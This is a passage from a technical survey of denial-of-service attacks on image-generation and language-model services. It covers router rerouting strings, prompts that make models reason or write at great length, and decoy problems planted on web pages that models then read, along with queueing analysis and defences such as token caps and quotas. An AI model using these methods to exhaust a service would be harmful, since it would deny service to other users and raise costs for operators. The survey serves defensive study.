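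Ahmad and colleagues found that for 20–40% of prompts, the small model's picture was at least about as good as the large one's. To match the large model's quality on every prompt, a service would therefore have to send the other 60–80% to the large model, and each of those would take 1.2 to 1.6 times the mean time per prompt.

A busy service cannot send that many prompts to the large model. The test cluster had 16 GPUs and received between 4 and 32 prompts per second. At 32 per second, the small model alone would occupy about 3.2 GPUs. The other 12.8 could run the large model about seven times per second, enough for 22% of the prompts. At 4 per second, the large model could handle every prompt. At the peak rate, a prompt sent on to the large model would take about 3.8 times as long as the average prompt. These estimates are based on the run times and assume that each GPU draws one picture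 at a time.

An attacker can make a cascade do its maximum work per request with ordinary prompts, because these often cause both models to run. Forcing a skipping sampler to run every step may be very hard by comparison. Anyone can collect prompts that trigger both models by timing the replies, since 0.1 and 1.88 seconds are easy to tell apart when the queue is short.

### Why a failed first attempt is wasted

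*HADIS* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, posted 2025, forthcoming at EuroSys 2027) gives two reasons why failed attempts by the small model waste so much computation in diffusion. First, the service can judge quality only after the small model has finished, because nothing in the half-finished picture reliably predicts whether the final one will be good enough. Second, the large model usually has to start again from pure noise. For example, Stable Diffusion XL stores four numbers at each position of its latent and Stable Diffusion 3.5 stores sixteen, so neither can continue from the other's latent. Language models waste less because a large model can check a small one's words with little computation and keep the acceptable ones.

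For some pairs of models, the large model can start from the small model's finished picture. When Ahmad and colleagues had Stable Diffusion 1.5 start from rejected pictures, overall quality stayed about the same with pictures from SD-Turbo and fell with pictures from SDXS, an even faster model. But according to Yang, Chen and colleagues, a model that starts from an existing picture still needs around 80% of its steps for an acceptable result, so this saves little computation.

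HADIS therefore adds a router that scores each prompt before any model runs and sends prompts that look hard straight to the large model. The score is a weighted sum, with fixed weights, of features such as the prompt's length, its rare words, and the number of objects and spatial relations. The remaining prompts go to the small model, and a discriminator still checks its pictures. With the same two models, adding the router reduced the share of late or dropped requests from 4.8% to 3.7%.

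The system also changes its pair of models as demand changes. These are the run times on an NVIDIA L40S GPU for three pairs, each of which suits a different time limit:

| Small model, large model | First picture accepted | Sent straight to the large model | First picture rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Lightning, SD 3.5 Turbo | 0.5 s | 1.3 s | 1.8 s |
| SD 3.5 Turbo, SD 3.5 Medium | 1.3 s | 13 s | 14.3 s |
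| SD 3.5 Medium, SD 3.5 Large | 13 s | 27 s | 40 s |

A prompt takes longest when the router classifies it as easy but the small model's image then fails the discriminator's check. With the last pair, such a prompt takes 40 seconds, which is 3.1 times as long as an accepted prompt and 48% longer than with the large model alone. A cascade can therefore leave the provider worse off under attack than running only the large model, although for SD-Turbo and Stable Diffusion 1.5 such a prompt takes only 6% longer.

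### Choosing from the prompt alone

A service can also do without the discriminator. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Aware Routing for Efficient Text-To-Image Generation*, trained a router to predict how good a picture each available option would give for a prompt. An option is a model with a set number of steps. The router picks the one with the highest value of

predicted quality − λ × computation

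where the operator sets λ. A prompt for a crowd may get 100 steps and one for a blank wall only a few.

The options in the main test required from 1.5 trillion to 1,197 trillion operations per image, a factor of about 800. Adding FLUX with 30 steps raised the maximum to 1,786 trillion. Whenever an operator adds an option that needs more computation than the rest, the maximum rises, even if ordinary prompts rarely use that option.

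The rule limits how much computation a prompt can trigger, although the paper does not present this as a defence. Predicted quality lies between 0 and 1, so no prompt can make two options differ in predicted quality by more than 1. The rule therefore never selects an option that takes over 1/λ more computation than the least demanding one. Raising λ under load lowers this limit for all users.

### Attacks on routers for language models

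The published attacks on routers and cascades described here target language models. Some people who steer a router may not intend harm. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) points out that a paying customer might look for wording that gets the best model's answers at the small model's price. On an image service, a phrase that reliably gave better pictures could spread among users who did not know it slowed the service for others.

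Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, looked for a short string of tokens that, when placed before any question, would make a router send it to the large model. Their search changed one token at a time, keeping whichever replacement raised the router's score most, and took 6 to 31 minutes on average, depending on the router. They tested four open routers set to send roughly half of all questions to the large model, and adding the string raised that share to 88–100%. Telling the router to treat the question as complex did not work well.

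The attack was weaker when they prepared the string on one router and used it on another. On a set of multiple-choice questions, it moved between 16% and 82% of the questions that would otherwise have gone to the small model. The results on three commercial routers also varied:

- On Unify, which sent about half of the questions to the large model anyway, the total price rose 1.7-fold.
- On OpenRouter, which sent only 4% to the more expensive GPT-4o, 9 of the 40 strings moved every question there and raised the price more than eightfold. The others had no effect.
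- NotDiamond was more robust. It already sent 82% to the large model, and the strings moved only 15–21% of the rest.

These are prices, not run times, but they depend on the baseline in the same way as the factors for image cascades.

An attacker with no access to the router can have a language model study complex questions and write a readable introduction resembling them to put before a question. In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that this moved 41–90% of school maths questions from the small model to the large one, depending on the router. These figures probably overstate what an outsider could do, because the researchers used the routers under attack to select the complex questions.

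A cascade is harder to manipulate than a router because the decision to use the large model also depends on the small model's answer. In *When Efficiency Backfires*, Sun, Chen and Li (2026) attacked both parts by adding text that alternately pushed the small model towards a wrong answer and the decision module towards rejecting it. With full knowledge of the system, they increased computation by up to 149% and run time by up to 109%. In their main tests on cascades unfamiliar to the attacker, they aimed for wrong answers instead, and computation fell by 14–57% because more requests stopped at the small model. Those tests do not show that text written to increase computation would work on an unfamiliar cascade.

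Filters are less effective than they first appear. Shafran and colleagues' filter detected 97% of the altered questions for one router by their unnatural wording, with 3% false alarms, but caught none once the attacker's search also favoured natural text. In tests by Sun, Chen and Li, the strictest filter stopped about 80% of attacks but wrongly flagged 46% of ordinary inputs. Zhang and colleagues' detector caught over 99% of attacks with fewer than 2.5% false alarms. Those figures are for known attacks, however, and an attacker could include the detector in the search, as happened with the first filter.

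### Would they work on images?

Sun, Chen and Li expect the weakness to appear in any system where a module decides whether a weaker model's output is good enough. In image services, whether it appears depends on which component the attacker tries to influence.

A router that chooses a model based on the prompt is the easier target. The one in HADIS adds up features that a user can increase by writing a longer description, including more objects and using rarer words. The attacker only has to push the total past the threshold, and can tell from the change in run time when this has worked. However, a prompt that the router classifies as hard skips the small model, so it causes less work than one that goes to the large model after the small one fails.

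The discriminators in DiffServe and HADIS score only the picture, so extra text cannot influence them directly as it can in a language-model cascade. The text has to make the small model produce a picture that scores badly, for most of the random noise the service might start from. This seems achievable, because the search by Du and colleagues already found words that made a picture fail a classifier's test, and a discriminator is also a neural network that scores pictures. A one-step model would generate the test pictures for such a search quickly. A user might not even need a search, because a deliberately blurred or distorted picture may score low even when the small model has drawn it correctly.

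The attack would also have to work on the operator's own models and threshold. The threshold is the hardest to predict because it changes with demand.

### Returning the small model's picture under load

DiffServe regularly recalculates the highest threshold *t* that its GPUs can support. The main condition is

GPUs for the large model × images per second on each ≥ *D* × *f*(*t*)

where *D* is the number of prompts per second and *f*(*t*) is the share that would fail at threshold *t*. If either rises, the service lowers *t* and more users receive the small model's picture. An attack then mainly lowers quality instead of causing delay.

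Ahmad and colleagues tested this with a five-second time limit and demand that rose and fell as it does on a real cloud service. At the peak, a version with fixed settings missed the limit or dropped the request in up to 19% of cases. A service with only the large model did so in up to 75%. The adaptive version kept the share low throughout, but it still drops requests that are predicted to finish late, so some users may get no picture.

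The loss of quality may be small at first. In the same study, a mixture of pictures from both models matched real images better overall than pictures from the large model alone. But that measure compares whole collections, so a user with a difficult prompt could still get a noticeably worse picture.

HADIS can also shorten the longest possible run by switching to faster models. Moving from the slowest pair in the table to the fastest reduces it from 40 seconds to 1.8. But HADIS makes a new plan only every 50 seconds, so a burst of rejected prompts could build up a queue before the next one. When Yang, Chen and colleagues switched suddenly from easy to hard prompts, the system moved GPUs to the large model as intended. However, they labelled the prompts by features of the text, much as the router does, so the test provides little evidence about prompts that look easy and then fail.

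A shared threshold also favours the attacker, because the lowest-scoring prompts are the last to lose access to the large model and the attacker's would be among them. In the estimate for 16 GPUs and 32 prompts per second, about seven ordinary prompts per second reach the large model. Adding 3.6 low-scoring prompts per second, or 11% more traffic, would roughly halve that number. With a fixed threshold, the same prompts would add 6.8 GPUs' worth of work to an already full cluster.

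HADIS does not reserve capacity for individual users or enforce fairness between them. An operator could limit how often each account may use the large model and return the small model's picture once the account reaches that limit. Shafran and colleagues suggest a similar defence for language models, which sets a separate threshold for each user to keep the share of questions sent to the large model steady. They note that this works badly for new users, because the service does not yet know their habits, and that an attacker could get around it by opening many accounts.

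## Image models that plan before they draw

In a cascade, the operator knows in advance how long each model takes to generate an image. Some newer hosted models plan an image before generating it, and the amount of planning can vary by prompt. OpenAI and Google both sell such models.

### OpenAI's complexity setting

GPT-Image-2, which OpenAI released in April 2026, has low, medium and high quality levels. Version 2.5 followed in September and added two higher levels, xhigh and max. Version 2.6 adds a setting called complexity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide*, complexity controls how much the model plans before rendering, while quality controls how much visual detail it can render, such as texture or small lettering.

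Complexity can be low, medium or high, and the default is high. OpenAI says in its general image guide that higher complexity can increase latency but can help with dense text, complex layouts and relationships between objects. In its example, the same prompt for a football team celebrating a win produced a large banner in front of the players at low and medium complexity, but put the sign in the stands at high complexity. OpenAI generated only one image at each level, so chance could explain the difference.

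If a prompt already specifies the layout, text and style, higher complexity may make little visible difference. OpenAI does not say whether the model plans less for such prompts.

The guide warns that complex prompts may take up to two minutes, which is its only figure for waiting time. Outsiders cannot calculate an amplification factor from this figure without a typical time or a breakdown by complexity. It is also unclear whether the service stops a request after two minutes.

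The prompt can also affect the amount of computation through the quality setting, which defaults to "auto" in versions 2.5 and 2.6 and lets the model select a level to suit the prompt. In the models before GPT-Image-2, a 1024×1024 picture took 272 output tokens at low quality and 4,160 at high, about 15 times as many. If the newer models have a similar range, a prompt that leads the model to select high quality could require far more computation than one that leads it to select low. Setting the quality explicitly prevents this.

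### Google's thinking models

Google sells its image models under the name Nano Banana. Its developer guide, *Nano Banana image generation*, describes a "thinking" process that customers cannot turn off. During this process, the model reasons about the prompt and draws up to two interim images to test the composition. The last interim image is also the final picture.

The July 2026 version of Google's *Nano Banana image generation* describes two thinking levels for one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (also called Nano Banana 2). The default is minimal, and customers can choose high. APIYI, a company that resells access to these models, measured roughly 400 to 1,300 thinking tokens per image for the newest model, Nano Banana 2.1, from October 2026, so the amount of planning can vary about threefold in ordinary use.

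The number of images per response may also vary. In 66 test requests to Nano Banana models, APIYI found that prompts with many constraints, such as a character sheet with four views, could return between 2 and 10 images. APIYI describes them as drafts plus the final version. Ten images is hard to reconcile with Google's stated maximum of two, and some may have been separate views rather than drafts. If each took as much work to draw as a normal image, the ten-image response would have required ten times the drawing work.

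### Do these models use diffusion?

OpenAI and Google do not disclose in their guides whether their image models use diffusion. Both companies charge for images by the token, but this does not show which method they use. A language model could generate a picture one token at a time, and a diffusion model such as FLUX also divides a picture into tokens.

In March 2026, Google listed one price for each image size, equivalent to about 1,120 tokens for a standard 1K picture and 2,520 for a 4K one. This suggests that the drawing stage does a fixed amount of work for a given size, whichever method it uses, so the method may matter less for run time than it seems. A prompt could more plausibly change the length of the planning stage and the number of drafts.

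### Why the length of a plan is hard to predict

A language model runs once for each token it writes, stopping when it produces an end-of-text token or reaches the operator's limit. The number of runs therefore depends on what the model writes, which depends on the prompt. By contrast, a diffusion generator fixed at 50 steps takes 50 steps for every prompt.

If an image service plans in this way, its run time is roughly

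run time = overhead + planning tokens × time per token + pictures drawn × time per picture

OpenAI has not published how GPT-Image-2.6 plans, so the formula may not describe it. The formula fits Google's description better, because Google counts thinking tokens and reports interim images.

A long plan slows generation more when planning takes up a larger share of the ordinary run time. The table applies the earlier formula, 1 + *f* × (*A* − 1), to hypothetical shares and plan lengths, with the number of pictures unchanged.

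| Planning's share of ordinary run time | Plan 5 times as long | Plan 30 times as long | Plan 100 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| 20% | 1.8 | 6.8 | 20.8 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 15.5 | 50.5 |

The provider can measure planning's share and set the maximum length, but neither company publishes both figures.

### Prompt rewriting and redrawing

Before image models with built-in planning appeared, services used language models to do part of the planning. With DALL·E 3 in 2023, for example, OpenAI had a language model rewrite each prompt in more detail before passing it to the image model. The rewritten prompt varies in length, but an operator can cap it tightly because many image models ignore text beyond a fixed length. That limit doesn't apply to a model's reasoning before it rewrites the prompt, which can be long.

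Redraw loops are another precursor. EPIC's loop, for example, runs the image model up to 32 times. Google's interim images serve a similar purpose, but their documented maximum is much lower.

A general language model can also handle a request before the image model does. A customer using OpenAI's Responses API sends the request to a model such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which calls the image model as a tool. Any attack that makes the language model write more would make this step take longer, even if the image model always did the same amount of work.

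Version 2.6 can also produce SVG files, which describe a picture's lines and shapes as text. The service first draws a reference image, and an "authoring model" then writes the file. OpenAI says the total price depends on how many tokens each model uses. An intricate pattern presumably takes more text than a simple logo, so a prompt's wording could affect the amount of computation after drawing as well as before it.

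When a service screens prompts with a reasoning model, the screening time also varies. Gu and colleagues describe an attack, From Shield to Target, that kept such safety filters reasoning at length, increasing their token use 13- to 63-fold and latency by up to 148-fold.

### Attacks that make language models write more

Most of the evidence that users can exploit variable output length comes from language models. An early attack, NMTSloth, changed a single character or token in a sentence so that a translation model failed to stop. On an ordinary processor, latency rose by 85% to 3,153%, depending on the system and the change.

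AutoDoS, an attack from 2025, needs no access to the model's internals. It arranges a request as a tree of topics and expands the tree so that the answer has more to cover. According to *ReasoningBomb* (2026), AutoDoS uses the model's replies to improve the prompt. Gu and colleagues report that AutoDoS increased a service's response latency more than 250-fold. Some of that increase may have been waiting time, so the answer did not necessarily require 250 times the work.

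Other attacks use different ways to lengthen the text. Gu and colleagues report these results:

| Attack | How it adds work | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Engorgio | Makes the stop signal less likely | Answers 2–13 times as long with full access to the model, 1.5–2.5 times on related models |
| LoopLLM | Leads the model into repeating itself | Answers reach over 90% of the length limit |
| ReasoningBomb | Causes very long reasoning | 6–7 times as many tokens as harmless prompts |
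| OverThink | Hides decoy problems in public content that the model reads | Up to 46-fold overhead |

An attacker can also slow a model down with an altered image. In *Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization*, Ni, Peng and colleagues (2026) attacked models that write about images by slightly changing the image and adjusting the prompt at the same time. Latency rose more than 4.6-fold on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and more than 36.6-fold on BLIP-2, an older model. Services that edit uploaded images might have a similar weakness if their planning stage reads the upload, but the experiments did not test image generators.

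### How the length limit affects the results

Gu and colleagues caution that when an attack runs to the length limit, the reported factor mostly reflects the ratio between that limit and the length of an ordinary answer. Suppose an ordinary answer has 100 tokens and an attack always reaches the limit. The attacked answer is then 5 times as long with a limit of 500 tokens and 80 times as long with a limit of 8,000, although the attack is no better in the second case.

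NMTSloth reports that 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models had an output limit between 500 and 600 tokens, far more than most translations need. If a translation that normally takes 20 tokens runs to a limit of 600, it becomes 30 times as long, which is close to the largest slowdown the paper measured.

The ReasoningBomb attack had an amplification factor of 6–7, meaning that it produced 6–7 times as many tokens as harmless prompts did. It also produced 286.7 times as many tokens as the attacker's prompt contained, but that ratio is not an amplification factor. To make attacks easier to compare, *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (2025) proposes testing them under the same conditions, with access only to the model's replies.

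The 250-fold AutoDoS result can't be used as an estimate for an image service, because the service may allow much shorter plans and drawing may take up most of the run time whatever the plan's length.

### Would these attacks work on an image model?

A December 2026 search of the preprint archive arXiv found no published test of such an attack on an image model that plans. The search could easily have missed a paper, but Gu and colleagues' table of representative attacks does not include one either.

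The closest result in their survey is probably TTSlow, an attack that used carefully chosen text to make text-to-speech models take up to five times as long. It shows that a text prompt can slow a model that generates something other than text. But a speech recording has no fixed length, while the user or the service normally sets an image's size before drawing starts.

There are reasons to expect some effect on planning. Google's models are meant to reason about complex prompts, and a prompt with many conflicting requirements gives them more to resolve. The difference between 400 and 1,300 thinking tokens also suggests that the length of the reasoning varies. However, planning a picture's layout may rarely need the tens of thousands of tokens that a hard mathematical problem can take, and the provider may stop the reasoning long before it reaches that length.

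Attackers would have some feedback for improving their prompts. Google lets customers inspect the model's thoughts and bills them for the tokens. OpenAI's version 2.6 does not provide reasoning summaries, so an attacker would have to rely mostly on response times. Another obstacle, according to *ReasoningBomb*, is that improving prompts by reading complete answers requires generating many long answers first.

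OverThink suggests a different way to attack image models that search the web. Google's image models can use search results to draw current events or weather charts. An attacker who put a decoy problem on a web page could lengthen the planning for other people's requests without sending any to the service. This is an inference from the paper's result on language models, and the attack would work only if the search returned that page and the image model worked through the problem.

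### Limiting the plan

The most reliable control is to stop planning after a fixed number of tokens. Each token requires one run of the language model, so a token limit also limits the planning work. Gu and colleagues distinguish such enforced limits from methods that only encourage brevity. In one study, asking a model to reason concisely shortened its answers by about 48%, but the request does not enforce a limit.

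OpenAI's complexity levels and Google's thinking levels might belong to either group. Both companies describe them as controls on how much the model plans or thinks, but neither gives a maximum number of tokens for each level, so a customer can't rely on "low" or "minimal" to cap token use. These settings are still useful for reducing ordinary waiting times, particularly for small edits, for which OpenAI recommends starting with low complexity.

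Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2)* lists a maximum of 32,768 output tokens for the model, about 29 times what a standard 1K picture needs. If the maximum also covers thinking, it leaves room for a very long plan. A provider could set a separate, much lower limit for planning.

The main disadvantage of a strict limit is that it can cut off legitimate requests that need more planning. When a request reaches the limit, an image service could draw from the unfinished plan. The layout might be worse, but the user would still get a picture, whereas half of a mathematical solution may be useless. The service would also have to limit the number of drafts, because a short plan could still lead to many pictures.

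Filtering out suspicious prompts is less dependable. *ReasoningBomb* notes that some attacks produce gibberish, which a simple filter can detect. Gu and colleagues report that the paper's prompts read more naturally and got past three types of detector more than 98% of the time.

Rate limits should count tokens as well as images, because a limit on images alone counts an image with a very long plan the same as one with a short plan. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2* page lists both limits, with 20 images and 250,000 tokens per minute for the lowest paid tier. The token limit would reflect the length of the plan only if OpenAI counts planning tokens towards it, which the page does not specify.

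### Who pays for a longer plan

Charging by the token can make an attack expensive for the attacker. Google bills for thinking tokens whether or not the customer views them. In August 2026, Google Cloud charged $3 per million thinking tokens for Nano Banana 2 and $60 per million image tokens. If an ordinary 1K request uses 1,000 thinking tokens, it costs about 7 cents, nearly all of it for the image. If a prompt could extend the plan until the request reached the 32,768-token maximum, the price would rise to about 16 cents.

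In this example, the plan becomes 32 times as long, but the bill becomes only 2.3 times as high. Prices do not show how much GPU time each token takes, so the extra 9 cents may or may not cover the provider's extra work. Google also does not charge for interim images, so it pays for the drafts that a difficult prompt causes.

OpenAI's prices visibly pass less of the cost on to users. Version 2.6 costs $30 per million billable image tokens, and changing the complexity has "no separate fee". It is unclear whether more planning raises the number of billable tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare* page states that text output from that earlier model is not billed. If the same applies to planning in version 2.6, OpenAI pays for longer plans itself.

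Token prices protect the provider better than they protect its customers. Many customers build apps in which their own users write the prompts. The customer pays for every token, while a hostile user with a free account or a flat subscription pays nothing extra. At the prices in the example, 10,000 ordinary requests would cost the customer about $700, and 10,000 with the longest possible plans would cost about $1,600. Most of the harm would still come from the number of requests. Ni and colleagues also consider free and flat-rate services the most exposed, and note that attackers who are charged for all their usage may mainly raise their own bills.

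Resellers can be in the same position. APIYI charges a flat $0.045 per request for Nano Banana 2.1, whatever the image size. If it pays Google by the token, it loses money when users' prompts lead to unusually long plans. APIYI warns that if a customer's software disconnects before the image arrives, the customer loses the image but still has to pay.

Customers may also find their bills hard to predict. In *I am confused on pricing for Nano Banana Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer reported 1,850 to 2,000 output tokens for pictures that should have taken 1,120, with thinking tokens listed separately. An app that lets strangers write prompts therefore needs to record the tokens each user consumes, because counting only pictures could miss much of the cost.

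## When slow requests become an outage, and how services limit them

A slow request delays other users when it occupies a GPU they are waiting for, and how long they wait depends heavily on how busy the service already is.

### Waiting behind slow requests

Suppose one GPU handles requests one at a time, in order of arrival. The mean time a request waits before it starts is

*W* = λE[*S*²] / (2(1 − ρ))

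This is the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula from queueing theory. Here λ is the average number of requests per second, *S* is the run time of a request, E[*S*] is the mean run time, and E[*S*²] is the mean of the squared run times. The load, ρ = λE[*S*], is the fraction of time the GPU is busy.

The formula comes from adding up the work ahead of a new request. The request in progress needs λE[*S*²]/2 more seconds on average, counting zero when the GPU is idle. On average, another λ*W* requests are waiting, and each takes E[*S*] seconds, which adds ρ*W*. So *W* = λE[*S*²]/2 + ρ*W*, and solving for *W* gives the formula. Because the run times are squared, a few long requests lengthen the wait a lot. As ρ approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the wait grows very quickly.

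The first row of the table shows a GPU that receives 0.35 requests per second, each taking 2 seconds.

| Traffic | Load | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 requests per second, all 2 s | 0.70 | 2.3 s |
| Same rate, 10% take 4 s | 0.77 | 4.0 s |
| Same rate, 10% take 10 s | 0.98 | 119 s |
| 0.49 requests per second, all 2 s | 0.98 | 49 s |
| 0.175 requests per second, 10% take 10 s | 0.49 | 2.3 s |

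An attack with an amplification factor of 5 on a tenth of the requests adds 40% to the total work but makes the wait 51 times as long. If the same extra work came from ordinary 2-second requests, the wait would be 49 seconds, so slow requests lengthen the wait more than their share of the work suggests. At half the arrival rate, the same attack raises the wait only from 0.5 to 2.3 seconds.

The share of requests an attacker needs to overload the GPU is

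share = (1/ρ − 1) / (*A* − 1)

where ρ is the load before the attack and *A* is the amplification factor against the mean ordinary request. At a load of 0.7, this is 43% of requests for a factor of 2, 11% for a factor of 5 and about 7% for 6.9, the largest factor found for a step-skipping sampler. These shares assume that the attacker's requests replace ordinary ones. If the 10-second requests in the example came on top of the existing traffic, the load would be 1.05, and the queue would keep growing for as long as the attack lasted.

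### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that no one abandons a request, and that the queue can grow without limit. It also gives a long-run average, so at a load of 0.98, an attack would have to continue for hours before the mean wait came close to 119 seconds.

Most services have many GPUs, which shortens the wait because a slow request blocks only one of them. With ten GPUs sharing one queue and ten times the traffic, a standard approximation gives a wait of less than 0.1 seconds normally and about 11 seconds when 10% of requests take 10 seconds. The attacker must send ten times as many slow requests as with one GPU, but the service still becomes overloaded at a load of 1.

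Bursts of requests lengthen the wait. Kingman's approximation, another standard result, accounts for burstiness using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between requests divided by the mean gap. It is 1 for independent arrivals. If it were 2 in the table's first row, the wait would be about 9 seconds instead of 2.3.

A timeout in the user's software shortens the queue only if the server also cancels the request. Otherwise the GPU generates images that nobody receives, while users who try again add more requests. Limiting the queue's length prevents very long waits, but the server then refuses requests when the queue is full, so some users lose service through an error instead of a delay.

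### A test close to full capacity

In *GateDrain* (2026), Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues tested this effect on a cascade that classifies pictures. A small model on the user's device answers when it is confident and otherwise sends the picture to a large model on a shared A100. Small changes to the pictures raised the share sent to the large model from 46% to nearly 100%. The large model took no longer per picture, so the attack added load only by sending it more pictures.

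The team measured how long the models took, then simulated the queue. In the simulation, the service received 50 requests per second, and the large model could handle 36.5. When half the requests came from attackers, the large model's load rose from about 63% to 100%. For ordinary users whose pictures reached the large model, the 99th-percentile delay, which only the slowest 1% of requests exceed, became 2.3 to 12.8 times as long.

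This range comes mostly from differences in the delay without an attack. Across four arrival patterns, that delay ranged from 0.13 to 0.76 seconds, while the delay under attack was always 1.6 to 1.7 seconds. Bursty traffic already slowed the service, so the attack increased the delay by a smaller factor. The system held at most 64 requests at 27.4 milliseconds each, or about 1.75 seconds of work, which probably explains why the delay did not rise further.

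### How busy image services are

*ServerlessT2I* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined a public cloud platform where customers run their own image-generation software. In March 2026, text-to-image work accounted for 28% of the platform's GPU use, more than any other GPU workload. Requests came in bursts. For 75% of the image applications, the gaps between requests had a coefficient of variation above 1, compared with 60% in a public trace from Microsoft's Azure Functions.

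At peak times, tens of thousands of requests could be waiting, and major customers could have up to 10% of their requests backlogged. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to scarce GPUs and bursty demand. An attacker would need far fewer slow requests to cause an outage during such a peak than at a quiet time. But a service that offers one model to many users may have steadier traffic than these customised applications.

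*Argus* found a similar problem in a commercial image service. Stable Diffusion XL takes about 6 seconds per image on an A100, so eight of these GPUs can produce about 80 images a minute. Peak demand exceeded the capacity of such a cluster, but a cluster large enough for the peaks would leave many GPUs idle at other times. *Argus* also found that batching does little to raise capacity.

*GENSERVE* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of services that produce both images and video, qualifies this finding. It found that batching, or generating several images at once, saved noticeable time for Stable Diffusion 3.5 at low resolutions, where a single image leaves part of the GPU idle. At high resolutions, batching helps little, so the single-server formula is a reasonable model of a GPU.

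The same study shows that long requests can block short ones without any attack. When 70% of requests were for videos and the system handled requests in order of arrival, bursts of video requests raised the 99th-percentile wait for images from 7.3 to 37.4 seconds. The share of images finished on time fell from 62% to 12%.

### Tests on language-model services

The evidence from language models is mixed. In *Chatter Attack*, Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a small reasoning model on their own server and sent it 20 requests per minute. Ten percent of the requests contained added text that led the model to express self-doubt and keep reasoning. The time to first token, the delay before an answer begins, rose two- to threefold. The server's output fell from about 80 tokens per second to fewer than 60.

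The added delay was tiny in absolute terms. In a related test on the same kind of server, the average time to first token rose from 22 to 40 milliseconds, which a user would hardly notice. The rise in the number of requests running at once, from 2.2 to 17.4, is more worrying. Miao and colleagues also report that extreme cases exhausted the GPU and stopped the service completely.

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, argue that attacks which only lengthen answers do little harm to other users of a modern server. These servers use continuous batching, which means they write many answers at once and admit a new request whenever one finishes. If a server has 16 places, one very long answer occupies one of them while shorter requests pass through the other 15. In their test, 50–75% of requests were attacks, but for ordinary users the time to first token rose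 by only 3–5.7% and the time per token by about 7%.

This protection fails when memory runs out. The server stores intermediate results for every unfinished answer, and this store grows with each token. If the next request does not fit in memory, the requests behind it may have to wait too. An attack designed to fill the memory lengthened the time to first token by up to 75 to 742 times, depending on the test. In the defence tests by Miao and colleagues, the store was only 17% full under attack, so lack of memory probably did not cause the delay.

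The results apply only partly to image services. Generating a large image with a diffusion model already keeps the GPU busy, so continuous batching cannot give other users spare capacity in the same way. But the latent stays the same size throughout the run, so a slow image does not gradually fill the memory. An image model that plans in text could have both weaknesses if its planner works like a language model and its drawing stage works like a diffusion model.

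### Overload from ordinary demand

A service can run out of capacity even if nobody attacks it. OpenAI introduced a new image generator in ChatGPT in March 2025, and within days demand exceeded what its GPUs could handle. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "our GPUs are melting" and announced temporary rate limits. Free users were to get three images a day.

Such an overload can look like an attack from the outside. On 12 November 2026, OpenAI's status page reported a high error rate for several of its image models. In the notice, *GPT-image-2.5 and 2.6 Sunburst & Flare High error rate* (2026), OpenAI said it had identified the errors and was working on a mitigation, but gave no cause. A faulty update, a hardware failure or a surge in demand could lead to the same notice. To show that an attack had occurred, investigators would need records of which accounts sent the requests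 and how much GPU time each request took.

### Quotas that count work

Many services limit the number of requests per minute. Jiang and colleagues point out that this limit can hold a customer back even when GPUs are idle. They also note that it treats all requests alike, though run time differed by up to a factor of 16 among eight popular image-generation setups on their platform.

Request limits may do little against slow requests. In tests by Miao and colleagues, limits per user reduced the average number of running requests only from 17.4 to 16.4, while a limit on answer length reduced it to 6.2. Blocking the attacker's IP address reduced it to 7.4, but the average rose to 19.3 when the attacker kept changing addresses.

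A quota can count estimated GPU time instead. This is fairly easy for a generator with a fixed number of steps, because the operator can time each combination of settings in advance. Xia and colleagues' scheduling system, for example, records the expected run time and memory use of each stage at different resolutions. Ye, Li and colleagues found that the time per denoising step varied by less than 0.05% between repeated runs with the same settings.

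A common way to enforce such a quota is a token bucket, an allowance that refills at a steady rate up to a maximum. These tokens are units of allowance and have nothing to do with text. If an account can save up *B* GPU-seconds and gains *R* more each second, the most it can use in *t* seconds is

*B* + *R* × *t*

With *B* = 60 and *R* = 0.1, an account can use at most 420 GPU-seconds in an hour. That is enough for 210 images at 2 seconds each or 42 at 10 seconds each, so an attacker who makes each image slower gets fewer of them.

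The estimate is less reliable when the work depends on the prompt, as in a cascade or an adaptive sampler. The service could then deduct the most work the request can cause from the user's allowance and return the unused part afterwards. This keeps the limit strict, but a user with little allowance left may have to wait to run a request that would have been quick.

### Limits on what enters a stage

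A work budget also has to apply at the right point. In their survey of latency attacks, Gu and colleagues distinguish an admission cap, which limits the work entering a stage, from an emission cap, which limits the results leaving it. An emission cap protects the next stage, but the capped stage may already have done all its work by the time the cap applies.

Their main example is an object detector that first proposes many boxes around possible objects and then removes duplicates. Attackers can make it propose far more boxes than usual. When researchers lowered the maximum number of final boxes from 300 to 10, the number of boxes passed on under attack fell from 152–300 to 6–8. The software applied this limit after removing duplicates, so the result does not show that the removal took less time. To limit that work, the operator would have to cap the number of boxes before duplicate removal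 starts.

TrackShield, a defence for software that follows objects through video, limits how many objects the software tries to match between frames. It applies this cap before the heavy computation. Under attack, the cap alone cut the time for the tracking stage from 140 to 13 milliseconds.

Image services also need to distinguish between limiting the work and limiting the output. If a service draws ten drafts and returns the best one, a limit of one returned picture doesn't reduce the work, so the limit must apply to the number of drafts. Similarly, the missing limit on the number of answers in vLLM mattered because the server copied the request before anything else could stop it. For a language model, a limit on output tokens restricts both the work and the output.

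Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker can stay just below the limit on each stage of a system and still cause too much work in total. In one test of TrackShield with a different tracker, an earlier stage that the cap did not cover took 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds. A service that rewrites a prompt, plans the picture, draws it and checks it therefore also needs a limit on the total work. The survey found no defence that researchers had tested against this kind of attack across a whole system.

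The loss to legitimate users can be large. In one of the survey's examples, a cap that almost removed the slowdown from an attack also discarded 58% of the genuine detections in clean video.

### Deadlines

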